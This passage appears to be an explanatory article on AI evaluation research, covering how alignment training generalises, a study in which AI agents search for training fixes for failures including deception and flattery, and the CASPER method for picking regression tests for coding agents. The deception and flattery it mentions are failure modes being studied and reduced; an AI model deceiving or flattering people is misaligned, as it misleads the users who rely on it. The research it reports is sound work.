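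The earlier results do not show that broad training reliably solves the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the advice conversations were the best of the many datasets Kutasov and colleagues tried.

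In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents were looking for whatever improved the scores, so a repair can carry over widely without anyone having found the cause.

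### Choosing regression tests when there are too many

The company can rerun its classifier on 2,000 messages in moments. Testing a coding agent on 500 tasks takes far longer, and developers may want to do it after every change. Muse and colleagues designed CASPER to find the tasks an agent does worse on after a change, without running all of them.

CASPER first divides the tasks into slices using records of the old version's runs. It measures ten things about each run, such as what share of the run the agent spent testing its code. A search program then looks for slices of about 5 to 19 tasks in which the runs were similar and the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.

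After a change, the new version runs one to four tasks from each slice. CASPER predicts whether the whole slice has got worse, improved or stayed the same, based on the change in the failure rate and the share of the slice sampled. It ranks the slices so that developers can examine the most suspicious ones first.

Muse and colleagues tested this on two changes of model and two changes of prompt:

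| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes improved the total, but each of them made some slices worse. Some of this may be chance, because one extra failure in a slice of five counted as worse, and agents vary from run to run.

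The researchers scored the rankings by how quickly a developer working down the list would find the worse slices, with higher scores being better. Random orders scored 0.40 to 0.45, while CASPER scored 0.47 to 0.54 with one task per slice and 0.58 to 0.61 with four.

Running four tasks from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, or 42 percent of the full test, so getting the better scores reduces testing less than it seems to. One task per slice needs only about 10 percent of the runs. A random order is also easy to beat, because a slice in which the old version failed every task can't get worse. Starting with the slices the old version passed would probably do better than chance, but Muse and colleagues didn't compare CASPER with that rule.

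A team without such a tool could draw its tests from the tasks that the old version solved. It should always include those where a failure would be serious and those most like the cases it has just repaired, then add a random sample to catch unexpected damage. If a repair breaks 2 percent of the tasks the old version solved, a random sample of 149 of them has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one broken task. The team would then need to rerun that task with both versions to check that the repair had broken it.
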